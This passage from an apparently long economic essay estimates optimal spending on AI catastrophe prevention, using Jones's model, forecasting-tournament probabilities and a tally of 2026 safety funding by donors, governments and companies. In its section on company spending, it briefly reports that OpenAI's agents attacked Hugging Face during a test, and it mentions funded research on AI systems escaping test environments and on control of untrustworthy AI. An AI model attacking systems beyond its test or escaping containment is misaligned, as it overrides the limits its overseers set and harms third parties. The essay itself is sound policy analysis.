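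Other people give future generations no weight, whatever the discount rate. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who is never born isn't worse off. W_F is then zero. This view has an awkward consequence, which Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. If we used up the world's farmland, the people of 2200 would be different individuals from those who would otherwise have lived, so we wouldn't have made any of them worse off, as long as their lives were worth living. Most people think we would still have done something wrong. However, someone can agree that we owe good farmland to whoever lives in 2200 and still deny that it would be bad if nobody were alive then.

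Even on a strict person-affecting view, the case based on living people still holds. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* adds that extinction might harm living people in ways beyond the years of life they lose. For example, a woman who has spent her life building a school or a family business may care a great deal whether anyone will carry it on.

The essay also suggests that most of the remaining disagreement is about how large the risk is and how far anyone can reduce it. Jones's model supports this. When ten years of costs are counted, the best budget rises from zero to 6.7% of GDP if every future birth is included at a 1% discount rate. It rises to 15.8% if future people are left out but the baseline risk is 10% instead of 1%.

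## How the budget changes with expert and superforecaster probabilities

Jones chose 1% as a cautious round number rather than taking it from a forecast. A table in *The Economics of p(doom)* lists published guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades). One person's guess is weak evidence, even if that person is well known. A few organisations have tried to get better estimates by asking many people the same questions.

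### The 2022 tournament

One such attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate on short-run questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the merged groups argued and forecast again.

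Accurate forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to reward it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers instead paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would forecast. These bonuses encourage people to think hard about the question, but also to study other people's opinions instead of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asks whether the incentives were bad.

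*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster in the XPT forecasting tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe, defined in the tournament as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

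Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and would not face embarrassment for decades if they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

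Asked where extra resources should go, both experts and superforecasters gave AI priority. They weren't choosing how large the total should be, so a superforecaster could consistently give AI priority and still think the total should be small.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI venues. Their median probability of extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%.

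These figures don't measure quite what Jones's model needs. The researchers were estimating the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some of the 5% may be futures in which everybody lives. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. A question about AI in general got 5%, while one about people losing control of advanced AI got 10%. The 10% should have been the lower number, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity.

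Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a similar problem. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 its forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. But the forecast on a separate Metaculus question about extinction before 2100 was only 0.3% when Michael Dickens wrote *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*. The first forecast includes near-extinction, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Metaculus users also lose nothing by forecasting survival, since they can't use their points if everyone dies.

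### The same equation with different risks

The table shows the results of putting the medians into Jones's equation for the best budget, keeping his other baseline values and assuming for now that all the risk falls within the next ten years. The third column uses the equation as printed, and the fourth counts all ten years of spending as a cost. The last column shows what the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would pay every year to remove the whole risk, with log utility, 30% growth and 3% discounting. All the budgets and payments below are new calculations, except the 87.5%.

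| Forecast | Risk | Jones's budget, as printed | Jones's budget, ten years' cost | Growiec and Prettner's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 5.3% of GDP | 0 | 7.6% of consumption |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 27% | 2.7% | 46% |
| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | 33% | 8.3% | 65% |
| AI researchers, higher median | 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 87.5% |

When all ten years count as a cost, the superforecasters' budget is zero and the AI experts' is more than $800 billion a year for the United States, so the disagreement about probabilities matters for policy. As printed, the equation gives even the superforecasters a budget five times Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP. If that were right, the disagreement would hardly matter, because every budget in the table would be far larger than any government has considered.

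The corrected equation gives such different answers because it has a threshold at a risk of about 2.4%, where the first dollar of spending buys a dollar's worth of safety. That dollar buys only 16 cents' worth at a risk of 0.38%, and $1.27 worth at 3%. Just above the threshold, the budget rises steeply, tripling as the risk goes from 3% to 5%. At higher risks, it grows more slowly than the risk. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 50% is ten times the researchers' lower median of 5%, but it gives a budget of 33% of GDP, only four times the budget at 5%.

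Growiec and Prettner's payment has no threshold below which it falls to zero. For small risks, it rises by about 2% of consumption with each extra tenth of a percentage point of risk. This is because it measures willingness to pay, which rises smoothly in Jones's model too. Removing the mitigable half of a 0.38% risk is worth about 23% of one year's GDP, or 2.3% a year for ten years, and removing half of a 3% risk is worth about 18% a year. Jones's model gives a budget of zero only when it accounts for how much safety the money can buy.

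It also depends on the assumption that the first dollars reduce the risk very little. If the risk removed rises with the square root of spending, as in the alternative tried earlier, the superforecasters' probability of 0.38% justifies spending about 0.03% of GDP a year, or $10 billion in the United States. The experts' 3% justifies 1.9%, or about $600 billion. Both budgets are then above zero, though they still differ by a factor of almost 60.

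There are two reasons to put higher risks into the equation than the forecasts. One is that AI could kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone. Suppose each catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of people, about the fewest that the tournament's definition allows. A person alive today then has a 0.56% chance of being killed according to the superforecasters' medians, and a 3.9% chance according to the experts' medians. These figures are rough, because medians from two questions can't strictly be subtracted. The corrected budget stays at zero for the superforecasters but doubles to 5.6% for the experts.

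The other reason is that Jones's baseline risk is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, whereas forecasters were predicting what will happen. A forecaster may give a low number because she expects governments and companies to take the danger seriously. If the experts expected safety work to remove half of the risk, their 3% would imply a baseline risk of 6%, and a corrected budget of 10.3% instead of 2.7%. It would be a mistake to use a forecast that assumes a large safety effort as a reason not to make that effort. The superforecasters, though, would have to expect safety work to remove more than five-sixths of the risk for their baseline risk to reach the threshold.

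### When the danger arrives

The table uses probabilities for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 as if they applied to a single decade. If the risk is spread evenly over the full period, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 0.05% per decade and the experts' 3% becomes about 0.39%.

| Risk spread evenly to 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per decade | 0.05% | 0.39% |
| Jones's budget, as printed | 0 | 5.6% of GDP |
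| Jones's budget, ten years' cost | 0 | 0 |
| Square-root version, ten years' cost | 0.0006% (about $170 million a year) | 0.035% (about $11 billion a year) |

Under the corrected exponential model, the experts' total risk of 3% justifies spending only if enough of that risk falls in the next ten years. The first dollar breaks even when the share is about 79%. The break-even share is 47% if the total risk is 5%, and 24% if it is 10%.

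Spreading the risk evenly across decades understates the value of safety research in one respect, because research done now could also protect people in later decades. Suppose people's ages are evenly distributed from 0 to 80, everyone dies at 80, and a research programme removes the same fraction of the risk in every decade of the century. To people alive today, that programme is worth about two and a half times as much as one that helps for only one decade. The experts' 0.39% per decade is then equivalent to about a 1% risk in this decade alone, which is still below the 2.4% threshold but much closer to it.

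The superforecasters expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030. They put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. If their 0.38% risk arrives 40 years from now, then on the assumption about ages above, half of today's population will have died of other causes and the survivors will have an average of 20 years left. Removing that risk would be worth only as much to people alive today as removing a risk of about 0.09% ten years away.

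Growiec and Prettner's planner is less affected by delay because she also cares about people who are not yet born. If the same 0.38% risk were 40 years away, she would pay 3.7% of consumption a year, about half of the 7.6% she would pay if it were immediate. Discounting reduces the value of the distant future, but 30% growth partly offsets this by making that future enormously rich.

If most of the danger is decades away, most of the spending can probably wait until people are richer and know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. But society can't plan its spending around a date it doesn't know. Superforecasters have already misjudged the timing of AI progress.

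### How the forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, but superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

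| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four tests aren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected explains all four results. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by something like 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities together, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts.

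That is evidence about AI progress, and it doesn't follow that the experts are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had been settled. The experts did worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. People who follow a technology closely may expect more from it, which would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

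Participants with better short-run records were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. One commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave the lowest AI risks. This supports the superforecasters only if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting AI. Individual forecasters also did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. It would be odd to treat either group as an authority on an unprecedented event like human extinction.

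The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.38% to over 1.5% if they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) or something similarly transformative arrives by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI that could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070 at 13%. The 0.38% is therefore low in good part because they doubted that such systems would be built by then. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For anyone who now thinks powerful AI is likely by 2070, a figure closer to 1.5% is a better reading of the superforecasters' view. Using 1.5% in the printed equation raises the budget from 5.3% to about 20% of GDP, but the budget remains zero when ten years' cost is counted.

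Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, was more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. It put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Only 13 people contributed to that estimate, and humanity could survive a takeover. They may also have thought about AI for longer than the superforecasters had, or have joined the group because they were already worried. The tournament's AI experts may have been worried before they entered the field too, since people who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of studying its dangers. This concern applies less to the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, most of whom work on making AI more capable, and their median was higher than the experts'.

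More recent forecasts also need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP. It first reported that the experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the report after criticism, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality, which is different from the probability of the scenario. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one, the answer would still be 23%, although no expert thought rapid progress was the most likely description.

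### Averaging risks or averaging budgets

Suppose a government thinks the superforecasters and the AI experts are equally likely to be right, and that all of the danger falls in the next ten years. It could average the two groups' probabilities and find the best budget for that average, or find the best budget for each probability and average the two budgets.

| Method | As printed | Ten years' cost |
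|---|---|---|
| Average the risks (1.69%), then find the budget | 21% of GDP | 0 |
| Find the two budgets, then average them | 16% | 1.3% |

Averaging the risks is correct in this model, because expected welfare depends only on the average risk. A government that gives even odds to a 0.38% risk and a 3% risk of extinction therefore faces a 1.69% risk. With ten years' cost counted, averaging the two groups' budgets instead leads the government to spend 1.3% of GDP on safety measures that are worth less than they cost.

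With ten years' cost counted, spending becomes worthwhile when the experts get about 76% of the weight, because the average risk then passes the 2.4% threshold. Someone who started out undecided and then counted the AI results as 3-to-1 evidence for the experts would give them 75%. That is so close to the break-even point that this version of the model gives such a person little guidance.

The calculation would change if the groups also disagreed about how well safety spending works. Suppose spending would be half as effective if the experts are right, perhaps because the same features that make AI dangerous also make it hard to control. The government should then average the risk that spending could remove under each view, and the experts' view would affect the budget less.

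Averaging forecasts raises another problem because a few extreme answers can dominate the result. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, but one superforecaster put it at 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament. Among 80 forecasters, that answer alone adds 0.27 percentage points to the average, making the average over 2,000 times the median.

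Medians ignore extreme answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. Geometric means, which multiply the forecasts together and take a root, can be pulled far down by people who are almost certain that nothing will happen, whereas ordinary averages are pulled up by very high forecasts. The lowest non-zero AI forecast in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* works out at about one in 100 billion by 2100. If nine people say 3% and a tenth says one in 100 billion, the ordinary average is 2.7%, but the geometric mean is 0.34%, close to the superforecasters' median. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, which is why that analysis leaves zeros out.

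An ordinary average of the forecasts is the right basis for a budget if each forecaster might be correct and there is no way to tell which one is. It is a poor choice if the extreme answers are typing errors or come from people who weren't trying. The evidence for medians comes from questions about things like test scores and the price of hydrogen, and nobody has tested which method works best for events as rare as extinction.

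### What interest rates might reveal

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, so it would be useful to know what investors believe. Borrowing can reveal this, whereas insurance and ordinary bets can't, because nobody could collect on them after extinction. Someone who thinks the world may end in ten years can borrow money, spend it now, and never have to repay it if it does. If many people thought this way, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

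In the standard formula, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ is relative risk aversion. The superforecasters' 0.38% would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate if all of it fell in the next ten years, and the experts' 3% would add 0.3. Interest rates move by more than that for many ordinary reasons, such as government borrowing or a change in central bank policy, so they can't show which group investors agree with. A 10% risk over ten years would add about one point. Only Hinton's 50%, if it applied to the next decade, would be hard to miss, because it would add about seven.

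Interest rates are more informative about growth. If investors expected AI to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, interest rates would rise by 8 percentage points with γ at 1 and by 16 with γ at 2, since people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. Rich countries' governments borrow at much lower rates than that would imply, which suggests that investors don't expect such growth soon. Slower growth would reduce Growiec and Prettner's payments, which assume growth of 30%. With growth of 5%, the payment to remove a 3% risk falls from 46% of consumption to 31%.

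But even this reading of the market is uncertain. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down even if total output is about to rise sharply. And most people who think AI might kill them within ten years probably wouldn't borrow as much as they could, since they would still owe the money if they were wrong.

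## What is actually spent on AI safety

Nobody publishes a total for what the world spends on AI safety. Donations, government programmes and a rough estimate for AI companies add up to between $1.3 billion and $7.4 billion for 2026, counting only work meant to prevent a catastrophe. Donors and governments supply $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion of that. The figure for companies is guesswork, because they disclose very little of their safety spending.

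### What counts as safety

A narrow count of safety spending includes only work aimed at catastrophic risk, while a broad count also includes work on general reliability, security and content safeguards. The table classifies five common kinds of work.

| Work | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model | Yes | Yes |
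| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a bioweapon | Yes | Yes |
| Securing a model's weights against theft | In part | Yes |
| Training a model to follow instructions | No | Yes |
| Content moderation | No | Yes |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards, so guarding them helps prevent a catastrophe. But a company would guard them anyway, because they are among its most valuable trade secrets. A narrow count of safety spending should include only the extra security that the company wouldn't have bought for commercial reasons, which is very hard to estimate from outside the company.

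Training models to follow instructions began partly as safety research. In the main technique, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. This made chatbots far more useful, and the number of papers on it rose from about 25 in 2021 to nearly 1,800 in 2025. If all these papers still counted as safety research, the field would appear to have grown seventyfold, largely because companies wanted a better product.

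Suppose a company spends $40 million a year on interpretability, $20 million on testing for dangerous capabilities, $100 million on securing its weights, $300 million on instruction training and $200 million on content moderation. Its safety spending is $60 million on a narrow count that leaves out security, $160 million if all the security spending counts, and $660 million on a broad count that includes all five items. Two honest people could therefore give figures for this hypothetical company that differ by a factor of 11.

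The narrow count fits the risk estimates better. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 5% presumably assumes that companies will train their models to follow instructions, since nobody would buy the models otherwise. If we counted that training as safety spending, the baseline risk in Jones's model would have to be the risk from models that hadn't been trained this way, which nobody has estimated.

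Some estimates count all the money invested in companies classed as AI safety companies, whatever work it funds. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), by the market research firm New Market Pitch, finds that investors put $626 million into such companies in 2025, up from $369 million in 2024. Those investors expect a profit, and a business can sell "AI safety" without doing anything about catastrophic risk. This method could also make the total far too large by including Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-first company and had raised $141 billion by June 2026, but will spend most of that on building and selling AI.

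### What donors give

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

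Most of the other figures in the table come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of donors that the donations platform Manifund keeps up to date.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments, many of them for several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million directed | $200 million | A target, on a page that Longview has since removed |
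| OpenAI Foundation | None | Over $130 million | Grants in preparation in June, only partly for AI safety |
| Macroscopic | $30 million given | Up to $100 million | Planned, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | About $100 million | A target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million recommended | $63 million | Recommended in September |
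| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million given | $25–40 million | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million awarded | $20 million | An estimate |

The amount spent is uncertain even for a single donor in a past year. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 spending at $409 million, which is $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure. That total combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The public list of Coefficient's grants also omits its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

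Coefficient's commitments also often cover several years of spending. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient paid out every grant evenly over two years, starting in the year it made the grant, its grantees would receive about $680 million in 2026, including instalments of grants from earlier years. If every grant ran for three years, the total would be about $510 million. The $1 billion would pay for only about $330–500 million of work in 2026, and the rest would go to work in 2027 and 2028.

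Some pledges never become spending. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the fund doesn't seem to have done this, and its website no longer mentions the pledge.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest donor to classify. In June 2026 Zaremba, the head of its "AI resilience" programme, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers protection against engineered pandemics, protection against cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only model safety clearly belongs in a narrow count, though pandemic work partly belongs if it protects against viruses that people design with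 AI. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, but an equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million.

Zaremba also writes that the foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the following year and $25 billion in the longer run. These sums cover several programmes, including disease research. Other foundation money is even less related to catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) describes $40.5 million in grants to community groups for purposes such as AI literacy and civic life, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for local services, arts and journalism.

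Other donors support several causes too. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and democracy. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 by cause and finds that 86% of the money, about $30 million of $34 million, went to AI.

#### Money that appears twice

Manifund's list, which includes a few smaller donors, adds up to $1.85 billion for 2026, but some of that money passes through two organisations, so adding their grants together may count the same dollars twice. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. BlueDot also makes its own grants, which Manifund expects to reach $11 million in 2026.

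Four of the organisations listed mainly pass on money in this way: BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons, a new service that advises several donors on their grants. Leaving out all four lowers the total by $68 million, or less than 4%. This removes too much, since some of their money comes from donors who aren't on the list. Longview, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund also pass on other people's money, about $340 million between them. If all of it came from donors already on the list, leaving it out would lower the total by nearly another fifth, but this is unlikely because Astralis, for example, has well over a dozen donors.

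Adding recipients' announcements to donors' would be a bigger mistake. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that FAR.AI, a safety research group, received in 2025. The group's main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are all already in the table. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a single Coefficient grant provided $28.7 million over three years, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to the donors' figures would count nearly all of it twice.

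Regranting, in which a donor gives someone else a budget to hand out, causes less trouble because the sums are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows a total of $5.1 million since its regranting programme began.

Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Counting an investment as AI safety spending and the donated shares as malaria spending would count the same money twice.

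Manifund has built a database of AI safety funding. When *Announcing Trace* introduced it, the database covered $2.8 billion since 2003, and by November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion. Manifund's *Trace* warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and that some donors' totals are guesses. For example, it puts the Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's list of donors has $40 million.

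#### The donors' total

After these corrections, donors will commit $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. The upper figure is Manifund's total without the four organisations that mainly pass on money. The lower figure assumes that Longview and Schmidt Sciences give no more than they did in 2025, and includes only a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's grants, half of Macroscopic's and 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. It also uses the lower figures for Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund and leaves out the smallest donors. Spreading Coefficient's grants over two or three years lowers the range to $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion for work done in 2026.

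Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune supplies well over half of the commitments. Besides funding Coefficient, Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grant round. If he and Tuna lost interest, the field would shrink drastically.

Much more money may arrive later. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future giving, starts from about $311 billion in assets, mainly the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In its base case, the amount these owners can turn into cash doesn't rise sharply until 2028, and they may then give it to other causes or keep it. Some donors are ready to give now, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that a shortage of people who can find and check projects is holding them back.

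### What governments spend

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, or about $125 million. The institute tests new models and funds research. It also leads the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

Only part of the £27 million is British government spending. The backers also include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contributions belong in other parts of the total. Canada also contributes, and four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

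A second British agency, ARIA, has allocated £59 million ($74 million) to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme first aimed to build a prototype AI system that would check other systems' actions before allowing them. It dropped the prototype in November 2025 because AI was advancing faster than expected, and turned to tools for checking software mathematically.

Canada has set aside about $37 million for AI safety over five years, and Australia about $20 million. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has provided $20 million for research on safe AI. It is now working with the military research agency DARPA and the AI centre at NIST, the government's standards agency, on a programme called AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million.

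These programmes come to roughly $280 million, not counting AI Forge. Governments announced them over about three and a half years, so the average is about $80 million a year. That is probably too low, since it leaves out the NIST centre and the EU AI Office. Adding their whole budgets would make the figure too high, because the NIST centre also develops standards for industry, and the EU AI Office promotes European AI as well as enforcing the EU's AI law. A range of $100–200 million a year for all governments seems reasonable, but the upper end is a guess.

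### What AI companies spend

The amounts companies disclose are small. Several of them set up a joint AI Safety Fund of over $10 million in 2023, which had given out most of its money by the end of 2025. In September 2026 Mercor, a company that finds experts to help train AI models, committed $5 million to safety research. OpenAI has pledged $2 million for research on AI and children (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, 2026), which counts as safety spending only under a broad definition.

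Some of the new money is for preventing AI systems from escaping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Mercor's $5 million fund covers research on AI systems that break out of test environments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections are meant to catch escapes and leaks before a company releases a model.

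Nvidia made a much larger commitment in October 2026, when it promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, but Nvidia can provide hardly any of the computing power in 2026. Because Nvidia makes the chips, its own cost may be well below $250 million.

Companies probably spend far more on their own safety research than all these sums together, but the amount has to be inferred from other figures. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned sale of shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to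 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

At that rate, Anthropic's computing costs about $18 billion a year. Suppose half of this is for research and training and half for serving customers, and that 1% to 10% of the research and training spending goes to narrow safety work. Suppose also that 3% to 10% of the staff do such work, at $1 million each. The last row adds other companies, which together might spend between half and three times as much as Anthropic.

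| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing for safety | $90 million | $900 million |
| Anthropic's safety staff | $160 million | $530 million |
| Anthropic's total | $250 million | $1.4 billion |
| All AI companies | $0.4 billion | $5.7 billion |

Every percentage here is an assumption. The high estimate is about 15 times the low one, and the published accounts don't rule out either. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal budgets could probably narrow the company's part of the range quickly.

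The number of researchers suggests that actual spending is nearer the low end. There were perhaps 1,250 AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025, many of them at universities and nonprofits. If half worked for companies and cost $1 million each, companies spent about $600 million on them, excluding computing. Computing could easily double this, because safety researchers need to run experiments on the largest models.

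Companies sometimes promise a share of their resources instead of a sum of money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, so an estimate of safety spending based on the promise would have included more than three years when the team no longer existed.

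### The total

| Work aimed at catastrophic risk, 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Governments | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AI companies | $0.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Total | $1.3 billion | $7.4 billion |

The total is more likely in the lower half of this range, since it would reach $7.4 billion only if all the generous assumptions about companies were right. On a broad count, the companies' share would be several times larger. If real companies divided their spending like the invented company above, even the low estimate for companies would rise from $0.4 billion to about $4 billion.

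Older totals are much smaller. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019, and a common figure for 2020 is about $50 million. The 2019 estimate covers only effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, so it is more comparable to the donors' part of the 2026 total than to the whole. Even on the low estimate, donors now spend 20 times as much as they did in 2019, so the 2020 figure is badly out of date.

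### Safety spending beside AI investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, which added up their plans after the first-quarter results. Alphabet and Amazon have since raised their plans. For every dollar the world spends on AI safety, these four companies planned to invest between $100 and $560.

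How much more the world should spend on safety depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove. This ratio is popular because it is easy to understand and sounds alarming, but it doesn't measure that reduction in risk, and it changes with the price of data centres. The town below the dam should spend $3 million on strengthening it whether the shopping centre next door costs $10 million or $1 billion. If chips became half as expensive and companies bought the same number, the ratio would improve a great deal with no reduction in risk.

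Larger investments in AI may well make it more dangerous by producing more capable systems sooner. If so, safety spending should probably rise too, but not necessarily in proportion. A method for detecting deception in a model might cost about the same to invent whether the model runs in ten data centres or a thousand, but guarding the data centres would cost more as their number grew.

The ratio also compares spending on data centres, which last for years, with salaries that pay for a single year's work. Some of the $725 billion goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services that have nothing to do with AI. Some also buys chips that the companies' own safety researchers use for experiments, so part of the safety spending is on both sides of the ratio.

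The ratio does help show whether the industry could afford to spend more on safety. Even if safety spending is at the top of the range, doubling it would cost about 1% of what these four companies planned to invest in 2026.

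## How large the gap is

Jones's minimum budget for the United States, 1% of GDP a year, is 53 to 310 times what the country spends on AI safety. The corrected version of his baseline gives a budget of zero, which would mean the country already spends too much.

### Budgets divided by spending

The world will spend roughly $1.3–7.4 billion in 2026 on work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Most of this comes from American donors and companies, though nobody has worked out the exact share. The table uses an assumed share of 80%, or $1.0–5.9 billion, to compare American budgets with American spending.

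| Budget, share of US GDP | Where it comes from | Dollars a year | Multiple of $5.9 billion | Multiple of $1.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jones's baseline, ten years' cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.18% | His rough estimate, ten years' cost | $56 billion | 9.5 | 56 |
| 1% | His minimum | $310 billion | 53 | 310 |
| 8.1% | Average of his simulations, as printed | $2.5 trillion | 430 | 2,500 |
| 15.8% | His baseline, as printed | $4.9 trillion | 830 | 4,900 |

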